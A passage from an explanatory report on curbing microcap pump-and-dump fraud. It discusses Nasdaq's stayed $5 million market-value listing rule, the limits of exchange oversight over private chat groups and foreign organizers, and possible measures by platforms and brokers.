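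The best figures on this cost come from a separate rule. On July 22, 2026, the SEC approved a Nasdaq requirement that every listed company keep a market value of at least $5 million. Nasdaq would suspend and start delisting any company that stayed below the minimum for 30 consecutive business days, without the usual time to recover, according to Manatt's *SEC Approves Nasdaq's New $5 Million MVLS Continued Listing Standard*. The following week, the SEC put the rule on hold after the Small Public Company Coalition and Cemtrex, a company already below the minimum, said they would ask for a review, according to *SEC Stays Nasdaq's $5 Million Market Cap Continued Listing Standard* (2026).

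An analysis of past data found 983 companies that would have triggered Nasdaq's $5 million listing rule. Nasdaq later delisted 486 of them anyway, but the other 497 kept their listings throughout the period studied, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC stays controversial Nasdaq $5 million listing rule pending review*. About half of the companies the rule would have removed therefore stayed listed without it.

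Some of those 497 may have been poor investments, and the figures do not show how many of the 983 were ever targeted in a pump-and-dump. But they suggest that small size alone is a crude reason to remove a company. Rules about who owns the float, or about selling huge numbers of discounted shares to a few investors, would address the problem more directly and affect fewer honest companies.

### What exchanges cannot reach

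Nasdaq told the SEC that it may be unable to see posts in private social media groups, or unusual trading on other exchanges or off-exchange. Nasdaq can demand answers from the companies it lists, but not from an advertiser on Facebook or the administrator of a WhatsApp group. When the SEC suspends trading in a stock because of recommendations by "unknown persons", those people can move on to another company's stock.

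Organizers abroad are even harder to reach. Some countries have blocking statutes, which forbid people to give certain records to foreign authorities. Nasdaq now considers such laws when it decides whether to refuse or delist a company. In September 2025 the SEC set up a task force on cross-border fraud, but the SEC still depends on foreign regulators to question people and freeze accounts in their countries.

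Social media companies control the advertisements that bring many victims into the groups. Several US state attorneys general want Meta to review these advertisements more thoroughly. Because the scammers use real advisers' names, the platform would have to verify who is paying for the advertisement and whether that person is authorized to act for the adviser. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework Act of 2025 allows the government to impose legal duties on platforms, banks and telephone companies to prevent and disrupt scams.

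An encrypted messaging service can still act against fraudulent groups, though its options are limited. WhatsApp cannot read a group's messages in transit, but members can report them, and the company can see when new accounts are adding hundreds of strangers to groups. It could close the groups and keep the account details for investigators. Closing a group too early could cut investigators off from the organizers, so platforms and regulators need to agree on whether to close a group or investigate it first.

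Brokers have the last chance to intervene before a victim buys. One person who wrote to the SEC about Nasdaq's rule asked why new customers did not get better warnings about high-risk stocks. When a customer puts a large part of their savings into a microcap that has risen sharply without news, a broker could show a warning and ask whether someone in a chat group recommended the stock. Organizers would probably coach group members to ignore the question. A short delay before the order goes through might work better because it would give the customer time to call the real adviser. However, it would annoy customers who had chosen the stock themselves. Brokers could test both measures on a random sample of such orders and compare how many customers cancelled and how much the others lost.
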